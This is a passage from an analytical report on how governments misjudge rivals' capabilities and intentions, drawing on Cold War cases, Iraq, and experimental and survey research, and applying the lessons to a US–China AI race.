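| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The analysts had watched the Soviets test their first ICBM repeatedly and assumed they would deploy it widely. But Soviet leaders had decided to field only a few and wait for a better missile, because this one was cumbersome and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, blame the mistake on Soviet secrecy, thin intelligence, biased analysis and deceptive announcements, but add that the successful tests gave real grounds for concern.

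Evidence available at the time suggested that the forecasts were too high. A panel of experts had expected 30 to 40 Soviet test flights by the summer of 1959 but counted 25, and concluded that the programme was proceeding at a "deliberate" pace. CIA analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch locations but could confirm only the test range.

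In August 1960 the agencies conceded, in an estimate that appears in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, that they could not positively identify a single operational launch site. Their forecasts for mid-1963 still ranged from 200 to 700 launchers. Army intelligence argued that the failure to find sites was itself evidence, and that ignoring it led to overestimates. The Air Force, which favoured 700, thought the search had missed the sites. It was also convinced that Moscow wanted decisive military superiority, and a government with that aim would presumably be building as fast as it could.

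Lowering a forecast was politically awkward. In January 1960 the secretary of defence, Thomas Gates, said that there was no missile gap, and explained that analysts now looked at what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson called the CIA's director before a hearing to ask why the basis for the estimates had changed. Checking the facts was also risky. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane whose pilot was on his way to photograph suspected missile sites, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended.

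Better evidence came from several sources. Satellites began to return usable photographs in August 1960, and the photographs improved during 1961. In October 1960 a missile exploded at the Soviet test range and killed many people, including the commander of the rocket forces. The Soviet government said he had died in an air crash, but American analysts noticed a burst of flights to the range and worked out over the following months that a new type of missile had failed. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them in 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. On 6 September the CIA's acting director, General Cabell (1961), told the White House in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor* that the existing estimate of 50–100 launchers was probably too high.

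The revised estimate, issued later that month and reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the Soviet force at 10–25 launchers and forecast 75–125 by mid-1963. The actual number in mid-1963 was 91. The agencies did not expect a large increase until a new missile was ready. A fuller text of the estimate, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), records many failures among the 39 launches from the test range that year. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists claims that the estimate put the number of ICBMs at exactly four, but that figure comes from the CIA's later analysis. Air Force intelligence still dissented, but it now thought there had been about 50 launchers in mid-1961; three months earlier it had said at least 120.

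This corrected a belief about Soviet strength but did not settle what the Soviets were aiming for. The agencies still thought that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practical, and Penkovsky himself warned that the missiles would come eventually. Reassurance between the two governments would not have helped much, because Khrushchev wanted Soviet strength to be overestimated and his government was encouraging the mistake.

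### How frightened Moscow was in 1983

In November 1983, NATO rehearsed its procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Miles (2021) recounts in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* that the fictional war began in Yemen and spread to Europe. Relations between the superpowers were already very bad. The Soviets had shot down a Korean airliner in September, the United States had invaded Grenada in October, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe.

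Many historians believe that Soviet leaders thought the Able Archer 83 exercise was cover for a real attack and considered striking first. *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83, and Miscalculation* (Jones, 2008) describes the episode as a dangerous and secret nuclear confrontation. Much of this account comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected to Britain. He attributed the alarm to Project RYaN, a Warsaw Pact effort to detect preparations for a Western nuclear attack. In 1990 an American presidential advisory board also concluded that key Soviet leaders had genuinely feared a sudden attack in those years. It cited unusual military activity during the exercise, including an alert of nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland, but could not determine how strong the fear was.

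Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues from Soviet, East German and Czechoslovak records that Moscow never expected an attack. RYaN was still a research project in 1983 and remained one for years. Similar exercises took place every year, and Warsaw Pact observers knew roughly what this one would involve. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, who was Soviet leader by the time of the exercise, told the head of East Germany's secret police that the United States was preparing for war but not willing to start one. He thought the Americans wanted enough military superiority to checkmate the Soviet Union without fighting. In this report's terms, he saw the United States as a deliberate racer. Miles also cites evidence that Andropov sometimes worried about a Western first strike, so his view may have varied.

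Miles seems more persuasive about RYaN and the exercise than about Soviet fear in general. Commanders can order an alert as a precaution without expecting an attack, and the Soviet military records that might settle the matter are mostly closed. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, accepts Miles's main finding and uses it to warn about judging one government's beliefs from another government's archives. He adds that President Reagan sought a more stable relationship with Moscow partly because he believed there had been a Soviet war scare. If Miles is right, this American misperception made both countries safer.

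### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It did not provide for routine inspections, and a state that suspected a violation could only complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention, became one of the three governments responsible for administering it, and then greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme.

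Much of the Soviet biological weapons work took place inside Biopreparat, which Moscow founded in the early 1970s and presented as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, its former first deputy director, later estimated that it employed about 30,000 people and that the rest of the programme employed as many again. One plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year in wartime. These figures are approximate and come mainly from defectors, but nobody disputes that the programme was enormous.

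An anthrax outbreak that began in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979 killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and several prominent American scientists found this plausible, including Matthew Meselson in the 1980s. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a nearby military laboratory, but they had no access to the site or the patients. It took more than a decade to establish that the laboratory was the source. In a 1994 paper in *Science*, Meselson and colleagues mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

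Western governments had suspected that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but they learned the scale of its biological weapons programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in October 1989. Britain and the United States confronted Moscow privately. Soviet officials continued to deny the violation, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

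The case looks like a clear example of deliberate racing, but it may also have involved misperception. Alibek wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that his superiors had told him the United States was hiding a programme, and that he believed them until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991. The United States had ended its offensive programme after President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. It is unclear whether the leaders who founded Biopreparat shared Alibek's belief or simply found it useful. Either way, the American decision to disarm had not reassured the people building the weapons.

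### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. The moratorium consisted of parallel promises, with no inspections. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, although it did not do so, and France carried out its first test in February 1960. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union began a series of tests. By the Russian government's later count, it carried out nearly 60 in little more than two months. In the memorandum of 6 September, Cabell listed the new tests among several moves meant to display and increase Soviet strength. He warned that Moscow might explode a bomb far larger than any it had tested before, and on 30 October it exploded one with a yield of about 50 megatons.

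A series of this size needs weapon designs, finished devices, measuring equipment, aircraft and crews. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev told the weapons scientists about the decision to resume testing at a meeting in July 1961, about seven weeks before the first explosion. They could hardly have designed dozens of devices from nothing in that time, so the laboratories probably did much of the design work during the moratorium, with final assembly and test-site work coming after the order. The 50-megaton bomb was an exception. Most of the work on it seems to have followed the July meeting, though it drew on an abandoned project from the 1950s.

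In a televised address in March 1962, President Kennedy said that secret preparations had been under way for many months and that the United States should never again accept a moratorium without inspection. He also rejected staying permanently ready to test, arguing that good scientists in a free society would not spend years preparing experiments that might never happen.

Kennedy and Sakharov could both be right, because a laboratory can prepare for a test long before its government decides to hold one. The moratorium banned explosions but allowed weapons research, which continued in all three countries. The United States had clearly kept some readiness too, since it exploded a device underground only two weeks after the Soviets resumed, though it needed almost eight months to begin a large series in the atmosphere. Preparation alone therefore did not show that Soviet leaders had made their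 promise in bad faith. Their rivals were at the same disadvantage whether those leaders had intended to break the promise all along or had kept the option open and used it when the Berlin crisis made it attractive.

### Iraq before 2003

Iraq did deceive inspectors in the early 1990s. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, it had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, but it denied for years that it had ever made biological weapons. It admitted producing them only in July 1995, after inspectors gathered strong evidence. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected the next month, and Iraq then handed over a large collection of documents. Kamel told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons.

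American analysts remembered Iraq's earlier deception and gave less weight to its claim to have destroyed its weapons. They saw Iraq buying equipment with both civilian and military uses, obstructing inspectors, and failing to account for old stocks. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They attributed their thin evidence to Iraqi concealment. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme and doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002, carried out about 700 inspections and found no hidden stockpiles. Officials who were sure the weapons existed could take this as a sign of how well Iraq hid them.

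The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Iraq had done much of the destruction in secret and kept poor records, so it could not prove what it had done. Saddam had also left some doubt about his weapons to deter Iran. The group concluded that he hoped to rebuild them once economic sanctions ended. The United States had therefore misjudged Iraq's weapons more than Saddam's intentions.

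In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Jervis argued that better analysis would have made intelligence agencies less certain that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but would probably not have led them to conclude that it had none. Iraq was secretive and evasive, and given its record, it was more likely than not to be hiding something.

### Which indicators helped at the time

Neither public statements nor secrecy reliably showed whether a state was building up its weapons. Tirpitz told the truth about his delivery dates and Iraq told the truth about having no weapons stocks, but Khrushchev lied about his missiles and the Soviet Union lied about its biological laboratories. The Soviet Union hid its rocket programme because it was weaker than it claimed, and hid its biological programme because it was illegal. Iraq hid the destruction of weapons. An observer who took concealment as proof of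 a build-up would have been right only about the Soviet biological programme.

Observers also misjudged industrial capacity. The Admiralty knew a great deal about German shipyards but much less about the supply of armour plate, which limited how fast they could build ships. What a rival can build depends on its scarcest input, so studying the single supplier of armour would have been more useful than counting slipways.

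The most useful evidence was the absence of traces that a large programme would inevitably have left. Suppose a search has an 80 per cent chance of finding a programme if it exists. It would miss a real programme 20 per cent of the time, so finding nothing is five times as probable if there is no programme as if there is one. If the search has only a 10 per cent chance of success, the ratio is about 1.1 and finding nothing is very weak evidence. The Army's analysts were right in 1960 because hundreds of launchers would have been hard to miss entirely. In the biological case, satellites could photograph Soviet plants but could not distinguish a vaccine factory from a weapons factory, so analysts could infer little about what was inside from the lack of firm evidence.

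This is also why a search does not need to be complete. In September 1961 the agencies believed they had good coverage of just over half the areas where Soviet ICBMs were most likely to be. If each launch complex had an even chance of lying in a covered area, and the locations were independent, the search would miss a single complex half the time. If there were ten, it would miss all of them about once in a thousand times. The agencies could therefore rule out a huge hidden force while allowing for a few undiscovered launchers.

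Analysts could also have checked whether any result would change their minds, because an observation doesn't support a belief that people would hold whatever they observed. The Air Force treated test flights as proof of a large programme and the failure to find launch sites as proof of a poor search. US officials reasoned in much the same way about Iraq, taking the failure to find weapons as proof of concealment when finding them would also have confirmed the charge.

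Insiders such as Penkovsky and Pasechnik supplied information that photographs could not, but no government could count on having such a source when it needed one. Two accidents also provided evidence, although Soviet officials explained both away. The explosion of October 1960 pointed to a new Soviet missile, and the outbreak in Sverdlovsk pointed to a weapons laboratory.

Observers could infer little about intentions from any of these indicators. Cabell told the White House in 1961 that Soviet military activity would probably not reveal a plan to attack until late in a crisis, because most of it would also fit a plan to deter or defend. Even when observers badly overestimated a rival's strength, they had some reason to think the rival was ambitious. Germany did want to challenge the Royal Navy, Khrushchev did want a large missile force, and Saddam did hope to rearm. Accurate estimates would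 have made these rivals look like less urgent threats, but would not have shown that any of them was a security seeker.

### How far these cases carry

A handful of famous cases cannot show how often governments misjudge their rivals, because historians and journalists remember spectacular mistakes. The September 1961 estimate that dispelled belief in the missile gap also covered Soviet medium-range missiles, aimed mainly at Europe. According to the text that the State Department published, new evidence left the earlier figure of 250–300 launchers essentially unchanged. US intelligence agencies had been badly wrong about long-range missiles but roughly right about medium-range ones, and hardly anyone writes about the accurate estimate. Researchers would need a sample that included accurate judgments, and surveys of how Cold War leaders judged one another come closer to providing one.

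The record of hidden programmes has the opposite bias, because it leaves out those that were never discovered, and historians can only guess at these. The Soviet biological programme stayed largely hidden for 17 years after the convention, and might have stayed hidden longer without Pasechnik.

The lesson also depends on which cases a writer chooses. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists pairs the missile gap with the American fear of a Nazi atomic bomb, and warns against rushing into an AI race on similar evidence. Hitler had decided in June 1942 not to pursue a bomb urgently, though the Bulletin accepts that the scientists who began the American project were right to do so, given what they knew. A writer who paired Biopreparat with the test moratorium could warn just as fairly against trusting a rival's promises.

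The missile gap was also an unusually easy misperception to correct. ICBM launchers in 1961 stood in fixed places and needed heavy construction and large support crews, so satellite cameras could find them. Algorithms have no such physical footprint, and a picture of a data centre reveals little about the work inside, as was true of pictures of Soviet vaccine plants.

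## Experiments, surveys and simulation games on reading a rival

Archives show what a few governments believed about their rivals, but usually only decades later. Researchers who want to know how often people misread a rival, and what corrects the mistake, have to question people or put them in invented situations. They can change one detail, such as the size of a troop withdrawal, and see whether people's judgements change. Little of this work concerns AI, and most participants have been ordinary citizens, although some studies included members of parliament.

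### The perceptual dilemma

In the early 1980s game theorists usually treated the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. The psychologist Scott Plous doubted that this matched what the two governments wanted. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) used a survey of the United States Senate and reviewed American and Soviet declarations. Soviet leaders did not take part, so he inferred their preferences from official statements and from the answers of people who stood in for Soviet political elites. He concluded that the two sides were misjudging each other's preferences, which he called a perceptual dilemma, and developed the idea in further papers in 1988 and 1993.

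*The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous, 1993) defines a perceptual dilemma as a situation in which both sides like mutual arms reductions best, both want above all to avoid disarming while the other arms, and each believes that the other would most like to arm alone. Both have the payoffs of a trust dilemma, but each thinks its rival has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 4 and racing alone at 3, but believes that the other values racing alone at 5. Each then expects the other to race whatever it does itself, and so it races too. Their conduct would look the same in a real prisoner's dilemma, so Plous asked about preferences instead.

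Two deliberate racers might give the same answers, because politicians have good reason to say that their own country wants peace and that its rival wants an advantage. If both superpowers had been seeking an advantage while describing themselves as peaceful, the survey would have found a perceptual dilemma that did not exist. The Soviet evidence is especially weak here because a government can declare peaceful aims whatever it intends, and the stand-ins may have repeated official declarations.

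Third parties have less reason to flatter either side. For the 1993 paper, Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what Soviet and American leaders preferred, and reported that a perceptual dilemma fitted the evidence better than a prisoner's dilemma. But in a separate Australian study, respondents from the federal parliament, a chamber of commerce, army groups and peace groups more often saw a prisoner's dilemma, and often regarded both superpowers as aggressive. Third parties know less about what the two governments want, so their answers may reflect the superpowers' reputations more than what the superpowers prefer.

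Plous accepted in 1993 that Soviet and American preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, but argued that the perceptual dilemma better described the more recent period. If that is right, rivals' preferences can change while their weapons stay the same. Researchers would therefore need to repeat any survey of American and Chinese officials, particularly after a change of leader or a large advance in AI.

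### Testing a rival with a concession

An experiment can avoid flattering answers by assigning people their preferences and watching what they do. In a second article, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) compared two strategies for dealing with someone in a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma. One strategy simply matched the subject's moves, while the other began with unconditional cooperation and then matched. Simple matching kept subjects' behavior, attitudes and emotions competitive in both games. Starting with unconditional cooperation produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma.

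This suggests that a government could learn about its rival by making a limited concession and waiting for a response. Suppose 60 per cent of rivals racing because of misperception would reciprocate, compared with 20 per cent of deliberate racers. If a government thought the two explanations equally likely, a positive response would raise its confidence in misperception to 75 per cent, and no response would lower it to 33 per cent. The test is weaker if a deliberate racer can reciprocate without giving up much, in order to get more concessions. Plous recommended a clear series of disarmament initiatives with a time limit, which restricts how much a government can lose. In AI, even a short pause might lose a government much of its lead if its rival is only a few months behind.

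The Soviet Union tried something similar in August 1985, when it stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. It extended the moratorium several times, but the Americans kept testing. American officials said they needed tests for as long as they relied on nuclear weapons. The Soviets resumed testing in February 1987, but that December the two governments signed a treaty to eliminate their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The American refusal to stop testing may therefore have shown only what the United States thought of a test ban, rather than a general desire to race.

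When researchers turned Kydd's model of reassurance into a laboratory game, players cooperated significantly less often than the model predicts, and reassurance depended heavily on their initial trust in each other. Concessions may therefore work worst between rivals with the least trust, even though those rivals need them most.

### Taking the other side's point of view

If governments race because they misread each other, it seems sensible to ask each to imagine how it looks to the other. According to *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, President Joe Biden reportedly regarded such "strategic empathy" as an essential part of his foreign policy.

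Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran a survey experiment on members of the public in China and the United States to study how each public saw the other. The results were consistent with the security dilemma, especially among Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective significantly changed the policies that respondents preferred, but it often made them favour escalation instead of cooperation.

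One reason may be that people use their own beliefs to imagine someone else's. *Putting Things in Perspective* reports three experiments in which perspective-taking made hawks more hawkish and doves more dovish. Kertzer and Renshon argue that people start from what they already think and don't adjust enough. An American who believes that only strength brings safety will probably imagine a Chinese leader who believes the same and conclude that China intends to build as much AI as it can.

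Perspective-taking can also increase hostility when it succeeds. Suppose Washington is 80 per cent sure that Beijing is a security seeker, and 90 per cent sure that a security-seeking Beijing would trust it enough to hold back. That puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 72 per cent, above the two-thirds that Washington needs in the trust dilemma described earlier. Its officials then study how the American AI programme looks from Beijing. They become 95 per cent sure that Beijing is a security seeker, but they also realise that it is frightened, and now see only a 60 per cent chance that a security-seeking Beijing would hold back. The chance of Chinese restraint falls to 57 per cent, so Washington races. To stop the race, the officials would have to make Beijing less afraid as well as correct their own misperception of its aims.

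These experiments are hard to interpret because a more hostile response may be correct if the rival really is racing deliberately. Researchers can encourage people to think harder about a rival's point of view, but they can rarely check whether the conclusions people reach are accurate, because they have no reliable account of what the rival thinks. When people shift towards escalation, researchers therefore often cannot tell whether they have misread the rival or corrected an earlier misreading.

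The direction of the effect is also disputed. *Patriotism or Pressure* (2025), a preprint on the South China Sea that has not been peer reviewed, analyses existing survey and experimental data from China and the United States. It reports that perspective-taking made people less keen on escalation, although only a limited part of this effect came from changes in how they perceived the security dilemma. Nationalism predicted hawkish views more consistently. The peer-reviewed study by Kertzer, Brutger and Quek deserves more weight, but it found only that perspective-taking "can often" lead to escalation. Both results could hold if the effect depends on who takes the rival's perspective and what the dispute is about.

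Abbe (2026), in a monograph for the American national security community, concludes that officials competing with China need perspective-taking but should not rely on it alone. Abbe warns that American observers lean too heavily on their own point of view (egocentric bias), while Chinese observers tend to see the relationship as adversarial. Abbe recommends building a workforce with more "cognitive flexibility". This seems more promising than telling a minister to imagine being Chinese, because a specialist who reads Chinese policy papers can draw on more than personal beliefs.

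### Haste and power

How people think may affect their view of a rival as much as what they know about it. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer found in *Shooting from the Hip* that people who judge intuitively favour retaliation and the deterrence model, whereas those who analyse carefully tend towards diplomacy. Their evidence came from an experiment that put people under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, a large analysis of texts from American officials in the Cold War, and a case study of President Reagan. Officials who have a day to respond to a surprising Chinese AI model may therefore be more likely to treat it as deliberate racing than officials who have a month. They could still be right, because the deterrence model is sometimes correct.

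Power may have a similar effect. Pomeroy, in *The Damocles Delusion*, argues that a sense of national power makes people rely more on gut feeling, which inflates their perception of threats. Experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites, and texts from American officials in the Cold War support this. The finding casts some doubt on the view that a secure lead would calm the country that holds it. If Pomeroy is right, an American government that felt far ahead in AI might become more afraid of China, even if China had done nothing new.

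### Which signals people believe

A costly signal reassures only if the observer recognises that it is costly and understands what it implies. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) examined this with a survey experiment on members of the Knesset. The experiment compared signals that a state pays for in advance, such as moving troops, with signals that make backing down later more damaging, such as a public threat. Both affected how resolved the state appeared to politicians and the public. But the politicians differed widely in how credible they found the signals, and their general attitudes to foreign policy explained these differences better than their military or political experience did.

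That experiment concerned resolve, a state's willingness to continue a confrontation. A government that wants to end an AI race has to show instead that it will hold back. An act can demonstrate resolve without reassuring anyone, so a signal that makes threats credible may not work for promises of restraint.

Observers may also disagree about whether a signal was costly at all. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), in *The Price of Peace*, argue that standard models wrongly treat cost as a property of the signal alone. They show that people tend to accept information that fits their general beliefs and dismiss information that does not, which affects how they interpret signals. In the earlier example, the offer to let foreign engineers monitor China's largest data centres had a likelihood ratio of 6, so an American official who began with a 20 per cent chance that Beijing was a security seeker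 should move to 60 per cent. If the official assumes that the real work is going on elsewhere and treats the ratio as 1.5, the figure rises only to 27 per cent. Suspicious officials start with less trust and may also be less reassured by the same evidence.

People also seem to respond differently to threatening and friendly acts. *Quick on the Draw* reports a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public, in which respondents saw mobilising even a small proportion of an army as aggressive but did not see withdrawing a large proportion as conciliatory. Some caution is reasonable, since troops can return and trusting an enemy may do more harm than offending a friend. But if the same bias applies to AI, rivals that each expand a little one year and cut back a lot the next could end up more suspicious of each other than when they began.

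Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* distinguishes four kinds of cost that a sender can choose between. The sender pays sunk costs at the start and commits itself to paying instalment costs later. It also pays reducible costs at the start, but can recover them depending on what it does next. Tying hands means accepting a cost that falls due only if the sender breaks its word. In AI, a government might use these mechanisms, in that order, by paying for monitoring equipment, signing a long contract to fund foreign inspectors, leaving a refundable deposit with a third party, or passing a law that fines companies for exceeding a limit on training.

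The deposit and the fines look more useful for reassurance than the money spent on equipment or inspectors, because they cost a government nothing extra if it keeps its promise. But they deter a government seeking dominance only if others can detect a violation and the penalty is larger than the value of a lead in AI. A government that expected AI to give it lasting military superiority would accept losing almost any deposit.

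### How groups read a rival

Leaders normally interpret a rival's behaviour with advisers, but the experiments give little sign that groups correct their members' mistakes. In *Diplomacy by Committee*, Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes (2025) ran a large experiment in which people judged an adversary's resolve either alone or in small groups. The groups began with significantly higher estimates than individuals and changed their minds less in response to new information. First impressions may therefore influence a committee more than any later signal, costly or not. If this also applies to judgements about intentions, reassurance would work best before a committee has decided that its rival is racing.

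An earlier study by Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and Wayne (2022), *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making*, looked at three biases that tend to favour conflict. One is reactive devaluation, which is thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it. Another is intentionality bias, which is assuming that people meant to do what they did. The third is taking larger risks to avoid a loss. Across three large experiments, groups were as prone to these biases as individuals. Neither putting one person in charge nor making the group more diverse helped much.

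The first two biases would both make misperception look like deliberate racing. An official with a strong intentionality bias might mistake a Chinese laboratory's commercial decision for part of a national plan. Reactive devaluation might then lead the same official to reject a testing agreement proposed by China that would have seemed fair if Switzerland had proposed it.

### Surveys about the rival's aims in AI

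Few published surveys ask Americans or Chinese what they think the other country wants from AI. Researchers have asked related questions, but the answers do not distinguish misperception from deliberate racing.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of public support for military AI in nine countries, asked respondents how much they trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly in the world. The researchers expected people with less trust to support military AI more. This is a useful test of whether suspicion encourages an arms race. But someone who distrusts China may think that it seeks dominance, that it is careless, or that it breaks its promises, and each belief would call for a different policy.

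*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) came closer to the subject. It asked how likely an advanced AI arms race between the United States and China was to lead to direct military conflict in the next decade or two. It also asked how much "losing an AI race" might affect society. This wording takes the race for granted and leaves out its cause. Two people could both put the chance of war at 40 per cent, one because she thinks China wants to dominate and the other because he thinks both governments are frightened. The sliders for the likelihood questions also started at zero, which may have lowered the estimates.

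People who build AI could have better informed views. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed machine-learning researchers on whom they trusted to develop and use AI in the public interest. It randomly assigned those working in the United States or China a question about either the American or the Chinese military, and compared researchers who had taken their first degrees in the two countries. Researchers generally had little trust in national militaries or in Chinese technology companies. The survey predates the current generation of AI, and it measured trust in an organisation to serve the public, which is different from a belief about whether that organisation is racing.

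Earlier surveys asked people in the United States and China about security more generally. Carnegie Endowment's *Perception and Misperception in American and Chinese Views of the Other* (2015) analysed polls of elites and the public in both countries, on the grounds that such beliefs probably influence policy. Those polls are too old to be of much use on AI, but they show that researchers could question people in both countries, including elites.

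A better survey could follow Plous. It would describe four outcomes (both countries hold back, both race, only the respondent's country races, or only the other does) and ask respondents to rank them from each country's point of view. If Americans and Chinese both ranked mutual restraint first but thought the other country preferred to race alone, the result would look like a perceptual dilemma. Respondents might still flatter their own country, and Chinese respondents might be reluctant to contradict their government. Researchers could reduce these problems by also asking each side to predict the other's answers and by questioning officials privately. Even with its flaws, such a survey would provide more direct evidence than questions about trust or the risk of war.

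### Playing out an AI race

Simulation games let researchers watch how people respond to each other in an AI race. The best-documented example is Intelligence Rising, first developed in 2018, in which players act as governments and technology companies and make decisions as AI becomes more powerful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on 43 games over four years. An expert in elicitation, the structured questioning of knowledgeable people, interviewed the three senior facilitators about what they had seen.

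The facilitators reported that races made the simulated world less stable and that cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players repeatedly negotiated international agreements, so talks could change the course of a game, but the agreements were often fragile and an unexpected crisis could upset them. Cybersecurity also mattered a lot, presumably because a team that can steal a rival's AI has less need to build its own.

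These observations describe recurring patterns but do not establish how often players raced or why. Three experienced facilitators may remember dramatic collapses better than quiet games. Players' motives are also hard to recover afterwards, because a team that raced may have wanted to win or expected the others to cheat. A facilitator could find out by asking each team in private, before and after negotiations, whether it expected its rival to race and what it would do if certain that the rival would hold back. A team that would still race is racing deliberately, while one that would stop is acting on its expectations, which the facilitator could check against the rival team's answers.

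The purpose of the game may also affect the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* explains that Intelligence Rising is meant to explore possible futures and raise awareness of catastrophic risks from advanced AI. A game that teaches players that racing is dangerous will tend to produce stories in which racing ends badly. Players may cooperate more than real governments would because the players have been warned, or race more because nobody suffers if they lose. The game is more useful for discovering how an agreement might fail than for estimating how likely it is to fail.

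### How well participants stand in for leaders

It is reasonable to expect presidents and generals to share many of the biases described above, even though they know far more than ordinary people. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of results from experiments on political elites and the public, and found that political scientists exaggerate the difference in how the two groups make decisions. He also examined opinion surveys covering 43 years, and concluded that many of the differences in attitudes come from who belongs to the elite rather than from its expertise. However, members of parliament who complete a questionnaire do so without intelligence reports, staff or responsibility for the outcome.

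In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) repeated and extended several survey experiments while changing how realistic they were. Telling people that a situation was hypothetical made no substantial difference, but adding background detail weakened the effects. An official deciding how to respond to a Chinese data centre has much more background detail than a survey respondent, so a single reassuring gesture, or an instruction to consider Beijing's view, may matter less in government than in a short survey.

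Government decisions probably depend more on who the advisers are than on the average response of the public. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer, Min and Schub, 2024) analysed 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose confrontation when hawks dominated the discussion, even after allowing for the presidents' own views. If perspective-taking makes hawks more hawkish and doves more dovish, a briefing on Beijing's fears could push an administration dominated by doves towards an agreement and one dominated by hawks towards a faster race.

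## How AI capability gains are read as threats

When a foreign company releases a powerful AI model, officials can read its test scores within hours and often try it themselves. It is much harder to find out why the company built it or what its government hopes to do with it, so officials tend to infer those intentions from what the model can do. Reactions to several models since 2025 show when this inference is sound and when it is mistaken.

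### From a new model to a hostile plan

Suppose a Chinese company announces a model that writes software much better than its predecessor. An American analyst knows that skilled programmers can also find weaknesses in computer systems, and imagines the Chinese military using the model to break into American networks. The company wants customers, but Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services, so the analyst gives the commercial motive little weight. When the company releases a better model six months later, the analyst begins to suspect that someone in Beijing planned this regular progress.

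Each step is reasonable on its own, since the model could have that military use and the company could not easily refuse its government. But a possible use is not evidence that anyone intends it, and companies with impatient customers also make regular progress. The more likely an ordinary commercial rival would be to release the same model, the less the analyst's belief should change.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 50 per cent chance that China seeks dominance, and China then produces a strong model. If a rival seeking dominance had a 90 per cent chance of producing one this year, and an ordinary commercial rival had an 80 per cent chance, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1 and the analyst's belief should rise only to 53 per cent. A second analyst starts with the same belief but gives an ordinary commercial rival only a 20 per cent chance. The ratio is then 4.5, and belief should rise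 to 82 per cent. The analysts disagree only about how likely an ordinary commercial rival was to produce a strong model.

If each release counted as independent evidence, the first analyst would need to see 13 of them to become as suspicious as the second is after one. But later releases should count for less than the first, because a company that already has chips, staff and paying customers will probably keep improving its models whatever its government wants.

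If no strong model appears, the first analyst should also revise their belief that China seeks dominance. That outcome has a 10 per cent chance if China seeks dominance and a 20 per cent chance if it does not, so the belief should fall to 33 per cent. Some Americans seem unwilling to make this adjustment. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Los Angeles Times that people in the American AI community are so convinced of AGI's importance that they cannot believe China isn't focused on it too. He said they wonder whether Beijing's stated interest in practical applications is "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". The US Air Force reasoned similarly in 1960 when it explained away the missing Soviet launch sites.

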